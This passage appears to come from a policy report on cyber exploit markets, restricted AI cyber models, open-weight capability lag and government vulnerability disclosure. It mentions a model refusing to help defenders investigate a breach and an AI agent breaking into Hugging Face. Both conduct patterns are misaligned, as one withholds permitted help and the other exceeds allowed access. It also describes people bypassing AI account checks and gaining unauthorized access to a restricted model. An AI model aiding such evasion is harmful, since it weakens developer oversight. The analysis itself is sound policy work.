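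Using an exploit can also let others copy it. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a hacking group widely linked to China had used its own version of one of the NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group had probably observed an NSA attack and rebuilt the tool from its traces.

The clearest case of apparent resale is an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna, which contains 23 exploits forming five complete chains. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three users in 2025. In February, a surveillance vendor's customer was using parts of it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it in Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but suspects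 there is an active market in "second hand" exploits.

Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. Any conclusion that Williams sold Coruna is speculation, and none of the public summaries of the court papers name the kit.

All of Coruna's known users were exploiting a flaw that Apple had already fixed. Apple released the fix in January 2024, 13 months before Google caught the first customer using the exploit, and the criminals were using it nearly two years after the fix. An escaped exploit therefore loses much of its value by the time it reaches others, at least against people who update their phones. The methods in the kit last longer. Google warns that several groups now have its advanced techniques for getting past the iPhone's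 defenses and can combine them with newly found flaws. Because Coruna spread a skill as well as a product, it is the exploit leak that most resembles the spread of a model.

### What controls on the trade achieved

Governments first tried to control the trade through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 the members, aiming at spyware vendors, added systems for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it.

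Security researchers objected that the wording also covered their work. A researcher might need an export license to send a foreign software maker a working exploit for its product, or to discuss one with a colleague abroad. Companies that sell tools for testing networks faced the same problem. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in 2015, it received more than 200 comments, nearly all critical, and shelved the draft. HP pulled out of sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal complications. In 2017 the members exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The US rules did not take effect until 2022.

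The controls affected vendors much less. Each member country decides for itself which exports to license. Italy gave Hacking Team a general export license and revoked it in 2016, after the company's emails leaked. Russia is a member, but the government that would license Operation Zero's exports is also one of its customers. China and Israel aren't members, although Israel, where NSO is based, follows the control lists voluntarily.

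The United States has also acted directly against sellers. It put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021 and imposed financial sanctions on people and companies behind the spyware maker Intellexa in 2024. In February 2026 it sanctioned Operation Zero and its leader, Sergey Zelenyuk. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* describes this as the first use of a law against the theft of American intellectual property. The sanctions freeze any property within US reach and generally bar Americans from dealing with the firm. CyberScoop reports that the Treasury sanctioned a second zero-day brokerage the same day.

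Sanctions and blacklisting have not visibly shrunk the zero-day trade. In 2025, four years after the NSO blacklisting, surveillance vendors and their customers used more zero-days than state spy groups did. Google reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was still exploiting new ones. The count might have been higher without sanctions, but this is fairly good evidence that they didn't cut off the supply.

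AI may weaken sanctions further. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* argues that cheaper exploits reduce the financial pressure sanctions are meant to create. Suppose a vendor spends $10 million a year, $6 million of it on exploits, and sanctions cut its sales to $7 million. It would lose $3 million a year and probably close. If AI halved the cost of its exploits, it would break even.

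The newest effort, the Pall Mall Process, began in 2024, led by Britain and France. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice under which governments promise to oversee their own use of commercial hacking tools, buy from responsible vendors and use export controls against the rest. More than 20 states backed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Ghana. The United States wasn't among the first backers, though the State Department soon said it would sign. Israel, Russia and China were absent. The code could reduce demand because several of its backers buy spyware, but it has no penalties and doesn't cover the home governments of NSO or Operation Zero.

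### Using a restricted model without permission

Claude Mythos Preview reached people outside Anthropic's list on April 7, 2026, the day it was announced. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of members of a private online forum gained access and used the model regularly afterward. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was by combining that person's access with details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor. The users reportedly did no hacking with the model. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems.

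This case resembles Williams's more than a burglary, because an insider's access did much of the work. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him. If each of N people has a chance p of leaking access in a year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

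1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each person with access independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, a team of 30 exploit writers has a 3% chance of at least one leak that year, and a group of 2,000 approved model users has an 86% chance.

Lindner's further inference, that China must already have had the model if a chat group did, doesn't follow from the evidence. The consequences also differ from those of a stolen exploit. Williams's buyer received the code itself, while the forum members could only use a model on someone else's computers, and Anthropic could end that access. But Anthropic had to notice the access first, and the group still had it two weeks later, when the press found out.

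Far more people misuse the ordinary versions of AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a trade in software that registers AI accounts automatically and gets around the checks meant to prevent this. Other tools pool many accounts behind a single relay, so the AI company can't easily identify the users or ban them permanently. One group linked to China pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. These users get a model with its safeguards on, so they still have to get around its refusals, which is harder than evading the rules about who may use it.

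### Copying a model, or stealing it

A rival can also train a model on another model's answers, without access to the original's weights. This is called *distillation*. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* summarizes Anthropic's evidence against three Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
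| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Anthropic traced these exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 each. In April the White House accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about them.

Distilling a model resembles rebuilding an exploit from observed attacks, but it is much easier, because the copier can ask as many questions as its accounts allow. It captures only what appears in the original model's answers, which may limit how well cyber skills transfer. Moonshot's exchanges concentrated on reasoning, coding and computer vision, and its next big model, Kimi K3, was very uneven in ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain its weakness at writing exploits. One plausible reason is that public versions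 of the American models refuse most exploit work, so their answers contain few examples to learn from. If so, the safeguards that frustrate some legitimate users also slow the copying of attack skills. They would do so only partly, because those skills come largely from general programming ability, which the copied answers do teach.

Theft of a model's weights would be the closest equivalent to the Shadow Brokers leak, with no patch to limit the damage. No one is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier cyber model. Weaker models have leaked through people who had legitimate copies. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked one of Mistral's models. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this danger by keeping the weights of their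 restricted cyber models and selling only access.

A thief would also have to run the model, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that most people's hardware can run only small models. Stolen weights are therefore worth most to a government or a large company, and they keep that value only until a comparable model is free to download.

### How far behind open-weight models are

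The most recent measure of that wait, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored about the same as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That lag is near the top of the range that AISI found in July, when it matched individual models against each other.

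| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models | 6–7 months |

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 of the 32 steps in AISI's company network and then stalled. Catching up seems harder on sustained attacks than on short tasks, though AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and regards the network comparison as weaker. Price is not an obstacle, since a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised rates.

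The average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones can hide a much longer lag on the hardest tasks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and published its weights soon afterward. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest closed models. On the V8 test of 41 known Chrome flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But it never reached the top level, running code of the attacker's choice, which the strongest closed models reached on an average of 20 flaws with their safeguards off. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. It was closer to the frontier in another test. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*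 reports that it solved tasks in a suite of long attack scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025 and that closed models first solved in early 2026.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "real but narrowing". That is true if we measure the gap in months, but how much capability a month of lag represents depends on how fast the closed models are improving. If the length of task closed models can complete doubles every d months, a lag of L months means they can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as open-weight models can.

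| Doubling time | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 5 times |

AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat it. The three-month row is only an illustration, but it shows how the lag could shrink from seven months to four while the gap in ability stayed almost the same.

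### Criminals with an AI-made zero-day

Several prominent criminal groups had planned a large-scale attack together using the zero-day that Google reported on May 11, 2026. Google found the flaw beforehand and told the developers of the affected software, which Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks may have prevented the attack.

The main evidence that AI had helped was the code's style. It had a neat, textbook layout, long help menus and many explanatory notes of a kind that working criminals rarely write. It also included a severity score for the flaw that the model had apparently made up. The type of flaw was also consistent with AI help. The developer had written an exception into the login process that contradicted the rule the process was supposed to enforce. Ordinary scanning tools look for crashes and dangerous operations and tend to miss such mistakes, while a language model can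 work out what the developer intended and notice the contradiction.

Google has high confidence that AI helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit. The evidence is stronger for the exploit, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code, and the result would look much the same. Some later accounts go beyond what Google reported. The Next Web wrote that the criminals had used the exploit before anyone knew of the flaw, and the Atlantic Council wrote that it would have worked across Google's products.

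Google doesn't know which model the criminals used, but thinks it probably wasn't its own Gemini. A model that anyone could buy was probably enough. The report came out 34 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and finding the flaw took careful reading rather than Mythos's distinctive skill at breaking through layered defenses. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told SiliconANGLE that there were probably many more AI-made zero-days that nobody had traced.

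### Which routes matter to whom

How well restriction works varies widely between users, and a general answer hides those differences. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight releases, recommends that anyone who claims restriction buys time should first name the groups affected and list what each could use instead. It also distinguishes the gap between release dates from the time a particular group needs to switch to a substitute and the time before that group carries out an attack.

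China can switch fastest. Its developers make the leading open-weight models, and its security services can get a model before publication if a domestic company will share it early. Distillation matters most in China's case because it improves the models those services would use. Stealing weights could provide capabilities that distillation misses. Chinese agencies also have skilled exploit writers and contractors, so they can manage without the best model for half a year.

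Russia has capable hackers but no AI developer near the frontier. It got exploits from an insider and probably from the second-hand market. Insiders could help it get models too, but an open-weight model is more dependable because no foreign company can see its queries or cut off its access. Open-weight models give a country in this position most of what it needs, with no risk of scandal.

Governments that buy finished spyware will mostly get AI through their vendors. The Atlantic Council expects AI to help moderately skilled vendors expand and to lower the cost of starting a new company. It also says some governments may use AI to build their own tools and buy less. A vendor that American AI companies refuse to serve can use an open-weight model for routine work and save its experts for the last stages of an exploit chain.

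Criminals can get offensive AI capability most quickly through resold accounts, and later through open-weight models that someone has packaged with ready-made attack tools. They can also use second-hand exploits effectively, because robbing many people requires only enough unpatched phones. Stolen model weights would be of little use to most criminals.

Restriction works best against amateurs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that when hosting platforms take down a model, many casual malicious users face a significant barrier, even though copies survive elsewhere.

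### How long the delay lasts

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues most strongly against restriction, on the grounds that this class of ability has already spread. In its tests, AI found all nine flaws in a set when it had a purpose-built *scaffold*, the software that guides a model through a task, and none without it. That result could also support restriction, because building the scaffold took months and considerable expertise, so a typical attacker without a frontier model would get nothing. The paper answers that spies and organized criminals already have the expertise, and that anyone can use a scaffold once somebody publishes it.

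That answer is convincing for simple flaws but less so for the hardest exploits. The widely available models also had good tools in July, but the best of them failed to take control of Chrome's engine in all 41 attempts at known flaws. The restricted models succeeded about half the time, so restriction was keeping a valuable capability from other people.

Restricting access to a model can't keep its cyber capability from others for long. For most cyber skills, the evidence supports a delay of four to seven months, and the upper end is more likely on Epoch AI's newer measure. The delay is longer for the best exploit writing. Kimi K3 hadn't caught up after 100 days, and a model that follows the old trend, without a jump like Mythos Preview's, would need 11 to 14 months. These figures assume that safeguards and account checks hold. A few people got into Mythos Preview through a contractor with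 a delay of less than a day.

Attacks may lag further behind, because users need time to adopt a new model. AISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AI-driven attacks in Britain began rising in September, seven months after Opus 4.6, and the NCSC partly blames open models. This single case is weak evidence, particularly since some of those attackers used illegally resold access to closed models.

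In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position on open models after a run of critical flaws, including the ones in PHP, that people had begun to call "Black October". But restricting models can also hinder defenders. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate because Anthropic's Claude Opus had refused to help.

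OpenAI introduced a stronger restricted model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, on November 5, 2026. If open-weight models keep trailing restricted ones by six to seven months, one of similar skill will appear in May or June 2027. If the hardest exploits keep taking longer to copy, it could be closer to the end of that year.

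## Whether governments and AI companies disclose what they find

The surest way to stop a secret exploit from spreading is to tell the software's maker about the flaw. Once the maker fixes it, thieves and resellers have much less to offer, but the government that was using the exploit loses it too. The US government uses the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (VEP) to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret. "Equities" are the interests different agencies have in a flaw.

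The VEP dates from 2010 but stayed classified until 2014. That year, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, denied this and revealed the VEP to support its denial. Agencies had barely used the process. Michael Daniel, Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, recalls in Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held, and only internally. In November 2017, seven months after the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools, the White House released a revised charter.

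### How the US process works

The charter applies to newly discovered flaws that aren't publicly known, including those that come from government contractors.

1. The agency that has the flaw sends a description to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. The agencies have five business days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
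4. If they disagree, their experts try to reach a consensus. If that fails, the Equities Review Board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency has seven business days to tell the maker. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year until it changes its mind or the flaw becomes public.

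If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a flaw it has kept secret, the board's members have one business day to reconsider. The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and secrecy, such as warning only selected organizations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

The board has representatives from ten bodies: the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, plus the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Defense's representation includes the NSA and Cyber Command, and Justice's includes the FBI. Nobody from outside the government takes part.

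The board weighs four sets of considerations. The defensive ones are how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it, and whether the maker would issue a fix that users would install. Against these, the board weighs how valuable the flaw is for spying, policing or military operations and whether there is another way to get the same result. The third set is how companies would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw, and the fourth is how disclosure or secrecy would affect relations with allies. The charter doesn't assign them weights. Katie Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk of many of its own flaws, because it can't tell how many other companies have built the faulty code into their products.

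Agencies don't have to submit a flaw to the board for review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar agreement, but they do have to report these exceptions to the board's chair. According to Zetter, sellers ask for non-disclosure agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that several buyers may hold, which are the ones most likely to be used in someone else's attack.

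An agency can also buy the use of a flaw without learning what it is. In 2016 the FBI said it couldn't submit the method it had bought for opening a locked iPhone to the government's disclosure review, because it hadn't bought the technical details. Governments that buy finished spyware are usually in the same position.

### What 39 disclosures mean

The government used to say that it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws that went through the process, but it gave no counts. It has published one annual count, 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws that the board had kept secret in earlier years. The law requires the intelligence agencies to publish how many of the 39 the makers then fixed, but they don't collect that data.

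The ten older flaws suggest that agencies disclose fewer flaws immediately than the 90% claim might imply. If the stock of flaws they keep stays about the same size, they must have kept at least ten new ones in 2023, so the 29 they disclosed immediately were at most 74% of that year's new submissions. They could still eventually disclose more than 90% to the software's makers, after using some for years. One year's figures can't show whether the stock is steady, and 2023 may have been unusual.

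The figure also counts every flaw equally, whether it is a minor bug in an obscure program or a way into every iPhone, and it leaves out flaws that never went to review. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter that the public doesn't know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones.

Proposals to fix this go back years. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* recommended seven steps for making the process more transparent and accountable. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposed writing the process into law, with disclosure as the default. Only the duty to report to Congress is currently law, so a president can change the rest after notifying the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a cybersecurity scholar at Columbia University, told Zetter he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep a flaw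 secret unless there is a reason to disclose it.

### China, Britain and the European Union

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The same rules restrict publishing a flaw before there is a fix, and bar people from giving unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, after an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software, and reported it to the project's maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

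The evidence that China's spies benefit is fairly good but indirect. In a 2023 study, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the industry ministry shares reports with the national computer emergency center, whose partners include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, so the security service can see them. Microsoft thought in 2022 that Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the first full year of the rule, but nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a particular report.

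Britain's process is closer to the American one. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, described it publicly in 2018. GCHQ starts from the position that it will disclose a flaw, then considers whether anyone can fix it, how much GCHQ needs it for operations and how much risk secrecy creates. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies review each flaw first and send harder cases to a board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre chairs the committee that oversees the process, which gives defenders more formal power than they have in Washington, but the centre is part of GCHQ. An independent commissioner, who also oversees surveillance warrants, reviews the process. GCHQ doesn't consider flaws in products that their makers no longer support, because nobody would fix them.

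The European Union also has a reporting deadline, but it covers much less than China's. Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) explains that under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers must notify regulators of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours. That duty took effect on September 11, 2026. Because somebody is already using these flaws when regulators hear of them, the reports are less useful to a spy agency than reports of flaws that nobody has exploited.

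| | Who reports | What they report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Government agencies, to each other | Unknown flaws they hold, with exemptions | Soon after finding them, then yearly reviews |
| Britain | Intelligence agencies, internally | Unknown flaws they hold, with exemptions | Soon after finding them, then yearly reviews |
| China | Makers, to the industry ministry | Flaws in their own products | Within 48 hours |
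| European Union | Makers, to regulators | Flaws that attackers are already using | Within 24 hours |

A company that sells in China and uses AI to search its own products could have to hand over many more flaws than it did in 2021. China's disclosure rule was written when a company might learn of a few serious flaws a month. In April 2026 alone, Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in one Microsoft product, SharePoint, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished.

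### One flaw, two answers

The case for keeping some flaws secret is stronger than critics often allow. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the 2017 charter, argued that agencies need some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). If nobody else is going to find a flaw, keeping it harms no one except the targets. Disclosure can also do harm, since a patch shows attackers where the flaw was and many owners install it late. A country that gives up its exploits cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same.

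The crucial assumption is that nobody else will find the flaw, and an example shows how much depends on it. An agency has an exploit for a remote-access product used by a foreign ministry and thousands of American companies. The exploit is the only practical way into the ministry. If the maker knew about the flaw, it would fix it quickly, and most American customers would install the fix.

Suppose the agency values the access at $10 million a year. If someone else finds the flaw, there is a 10% chance that they will attack American companies with it and a 90% chance that they will report it. An attack would do $200 million in damage, so each discovery by an outsider costs $20 million on average. If outsiders would find the flaw λ times a year on average, then keeping it makes sense only if

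$10 million > λ × 10% × $200 million.

The two sides are equal when λ is 0.5, which means the flaw would stay secret for two years on average.

| Average time before someone else finds it | Expected damage, at a yearly rate | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 17 years (RAND's 5.7% a year) | $1.2 million | Keep |
| 3 years | $6.7 million | Keep |
| 18 months | $13.3 million | Disclose |
| 3 months | $80 million | Disclose |

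The two middle rows show the range for rediscovery that the 2026 reports of old flaws imply. So the right answer, which used to be obvious, is now doubtful, even though the ministry, the product and the operation are the same.

If the product were rare in the United States and an attack would do only $20 million in damage, the expected damage at three months would be $8 million a year. The agency should still keep the flaw, though it would probably work for only a few months. So faster rediscovery affects flaws in popular products much more than flaws in products that mostly foreign targets use.

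The $200 million should include only the damage that disclosure would prevent. AI somewhat strengthens the case for keeping flaws secret, because if a product has hundreds of flaws that a model can find, an attacker who loses one can use another, and disclosing it prevents very little damage. Security specialists have argued for years about whether flaws are so plentiful that fixing one hardly matters. Mozilla's clean-up of Firefox with Mythos Preview suggests that a product can have many flaws, but also that its maker can remove them in bulk. If makers do this, each remaining flaw will matter more, and so will disclosing it.

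The process is also slow for a flaw that lasts only three months. Even when every agency agrees, disclosure can take 13 business days after notification, and there is an 18% chance that somebody else will find such a flaw in that time. If the board keeps the flaw secret, there is a 98% chance that somebody else will find it before the first yearly review.

### When a company's model finds the flaws

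None of these procedures governs what an American AI company does with flaws that its model finds in other people's software. The VEP covers flaws the government holds, so whether a flaw is reviewed depends more on who ran the search than on whose model it was. If the NSA searches an open-source library with Anthropic's model, it has to send what it finds to the board, but if Anthropic searches the same library, Anthropic decides whom to tell.

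The three biggest American developers all tell the maker first, but their published policies differ on how long they wait before going public.

| | Time before publication | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google (2025) | 90 days, plus 30 more for users to install a fix that arrives in time | Announces within a week that it has reported a flaw, naming the maker and product but giving no details |
| Anthropic (2026) | 90 days, with up to 45 more before it publishes technical details | People check reports before sending them |
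| OpenAI (2025) | No fixed deadline by default | Keeps the option of publishing earlier if the public interest requires it |

Google's terms are those of Project Zero, its team of flaw hunters. Project Zero tested the early announcement together with Big Sleep, the company's AI system for finding flaws. A fixed deadline pressures a slow maker and works well for one report to one large company, but much less well for hundreds of reports to volunteers. A maintainer who can fix ten flaws in 90 days and receives 50 will have 40 unfixed flaws when the deadline passes, and publishing them would help attackers.

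In Project Glasswing, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers by May 22, and the maintainers had fixed 75 (14%), according to disclose.io, a project that promotes safe channels for reporting flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to disclose.io's newsletter, *Policy Pulse* (2026). *Policy Pulse* also reports that by the start of September, Anthropic had disclosed 2,300 flaws in 392 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 421 of those flaws (18%). Many of the reports were recent, so the share will have risen since.

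Slower disclosure leaves Anthropic holding thousands of secret flaws. In July, *Policy Pulse* reported that Glasswing had surfaced 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, and 90.6% of those that reviewers had checked were real. If that rate holds for the rest, about 5,600 were real, and at least 3,300 of them still hadn't reached the maintainers in September. By comparison, RAND's BUSBY group probably had about 90 working exploits at a time. Anthropic's list contains flaws rather than exploits, and Anthropic means to disclose them, but a thief with a good model could turn some of them into exploits.

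Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that this kind of secrecy has lost much of its point because attackers can ask their own model instead of reading a report. He also argues that the bottleneck for both attackers and defenders is now working out which of the model's findings are real. The second point weakens the first, because if checking is the hard part, an already-checked list is worth protecting even when the raw findings aren't. His argument applies much better to unchecked reports about popular software.

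Flaws in shared code create another problem, because many companies need the fix at the same time. OpenAI published a five-stage plan for this in October, based on its experience with the PHP flaws. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, the plan lets the maintainers decide who learns first. In the exploit trade, by contrast, the finder chooses the buyer. Moussouris, who now runs Luta Security, compares the PHP case with Dan Kaminsky's 2008 discovery of a flaw in the internet's address system, which many companies secretly worked together to fix. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more of these joint disclosures as people use AI to search the same basic code. Each additional company that gets early notice increases the risk of a leak.

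Unlike an exploit broker, an AI company has good reasons to disclose the flaws it finds. Its product is the model, so publicizing a flaw the model found advertises the product instead of using it up. But this applies only to searches the company runs itself. Its disclosure policy doesn't bind a customer who uses the model to find a flaw in someone else's software.

### Who else hears early

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable cyber models before their release. It also ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. *Policy Pulse* criticizes the order for providing no way for the flaws that models find to reach defenders. The order is about measuring the models' abilities, but an agency could search a lot of software in 30 days,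 and the VEP would be the only public procedure governing any flaws it found.

The clearinghouse opened in July as Gold Eagle. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense run it together, and argues that the government can keep pace only if it sets priorities across agencies. The law firm Wiley, in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), notes that Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing disclosure programs. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts consider the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but think it could help organizations decide what to patch first.

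The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, hacks foreign networks and also helps run Gold Eagle, which collects reports of unfixed flaws. China's system shows why companies might worry about that. The American program is voluntary, however, so a company that distrusts it can report flaws directly to the maker instead. Gold Eagle will get good reports only if companies believe that the department's hackers can't use them. A public rule against such use would do the NSA little harm as long as it can run the models itself.

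*Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, June 24, 2026) reported that tests of Anthropic's commercial model Mythos had found flaws in classified US systems. These were apparently the tests that Senator Warner had described. If such a flaw is in software that only the government uses, the agency should fix it and need not tell anyone outside. If it is in a commercial product, the agency can keep the flaw for use against others only by leaving its own copies vulnerable or protecting them in some other way. Searching its own networks with a model should therefore push an agency toward disclosure, because the search shows where it is exposed.

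### Replacing the process

Healey and Daniel, the former White House adviser, argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the United States should move beyond the VEP and change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations, because AI will find so many more of them. The VEP began with a small number of flaws, some so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted the makers to know about them. Under the process, officials discuss each flaw separately. If an agency's model found 1,000 flaws a month, a board that spent ten minutes on each would need 167 hours a month, or about four working weeks.

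In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, published in July, Healey (2026) expects a return to the early 2000s, when widespread flaws caused most incidents, rather than deceptive intrusions. He cites SQL Slammer, a self-spreading program that disrupted the internet in January 2003 and led the bank where he worked to disconnect for a week. If he is right, a flaw kept secret does more damage than the board usually assumes, and the break-even point in the example moves toward disclosure.

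Instead of reviewing every flaw case by case, the government could automatically disclose flaws in popular software unless an agency asks for an exception within a few days. Exceptions could expire after a month instead of a year. For a flaw that others take three months on average to find, the shorter limit would cut the chance that someone finds it before the next review from 98% to 28%. The board could then spend its time on the few flaws that are hard to find, valuable and rare in American systems.

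Melissa Hathaway, who led cybersecurity reviews for two presidents, thinks the bigger problem is getting flaws fixed. The abstract of her article, reproduced in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), calls for governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency teams to coordinate repairs nationally and internationally, and for sustained investment in automated repair. Disclosing every flaw does little good if the makers can't fix them. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that most of the flaws now being found are known kinds of mistakes that makers could have fixed long ago, and that little work will remain after a large clean-up. If so, a temporary repair effort would be enough, and a permanent replacement for the VEP would be less urgent. But a single clean-up is unlikely to be enough, because new code keeps arriving and better models keep finding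 flaws that earlier ones missed.

If flaws stay usable for less time, governments can be expected to disclose more of the flaws they find in phones, browsers and common business software, and to do it sooner, while keeping those in unusual or rarely patched products. However, agencies short of working exploits will be more reluctant to give up those they have left, according to Ofonagoro (2026) in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*. In the example, doubling the exploit's value to $20 million a year would justify keeping a flaw that lasts 18 months, but not one that lasts three months.

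The government's figures could test this prediction. If agencies are searching with models and disclosing what they find, the number of flaws disclosed each year should rise from 39 into the hundreds, and a smaller share of them should be flaws the board had previously kept. A total that stays around 39 would mean agencies aren't searching much, aren't submitting what they find, or are keeping far more of it than they used to.

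## Whether attackers or defenders gain

Disclosing a flaw protects nobody until the maker fixes it and the people who run the software install the fix. AI models have sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them or installing the fixes. Defenders could therefore find more flaws than attackers and still be worse off for years.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on whose defense we mean, which software they run and how long we wait. The useful question is whether AI will increase or reduce the damage attackers do to a particular organization over a particular period. Someone whose browser updates itself might be safer within two years, while a hospital with old equipment might be worse off for ten. The effect also varies by attacker. A spy agency could lose its phone exploits in the same year that criminals learn to break into unpatched office servers for a few dollars.

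### How many flaws remain

Suppose programmers add a new flaws to a product each year, and the maker finds and fixes a fraction f of the existing ones. The number of flaws, S, rises when a is larger than f × S and falls when it is smaller, so it settles where the two are equal:

S = a / f

| New flaws a year (a) | Share found and fixed each year (f) | Flaws the product settles at |
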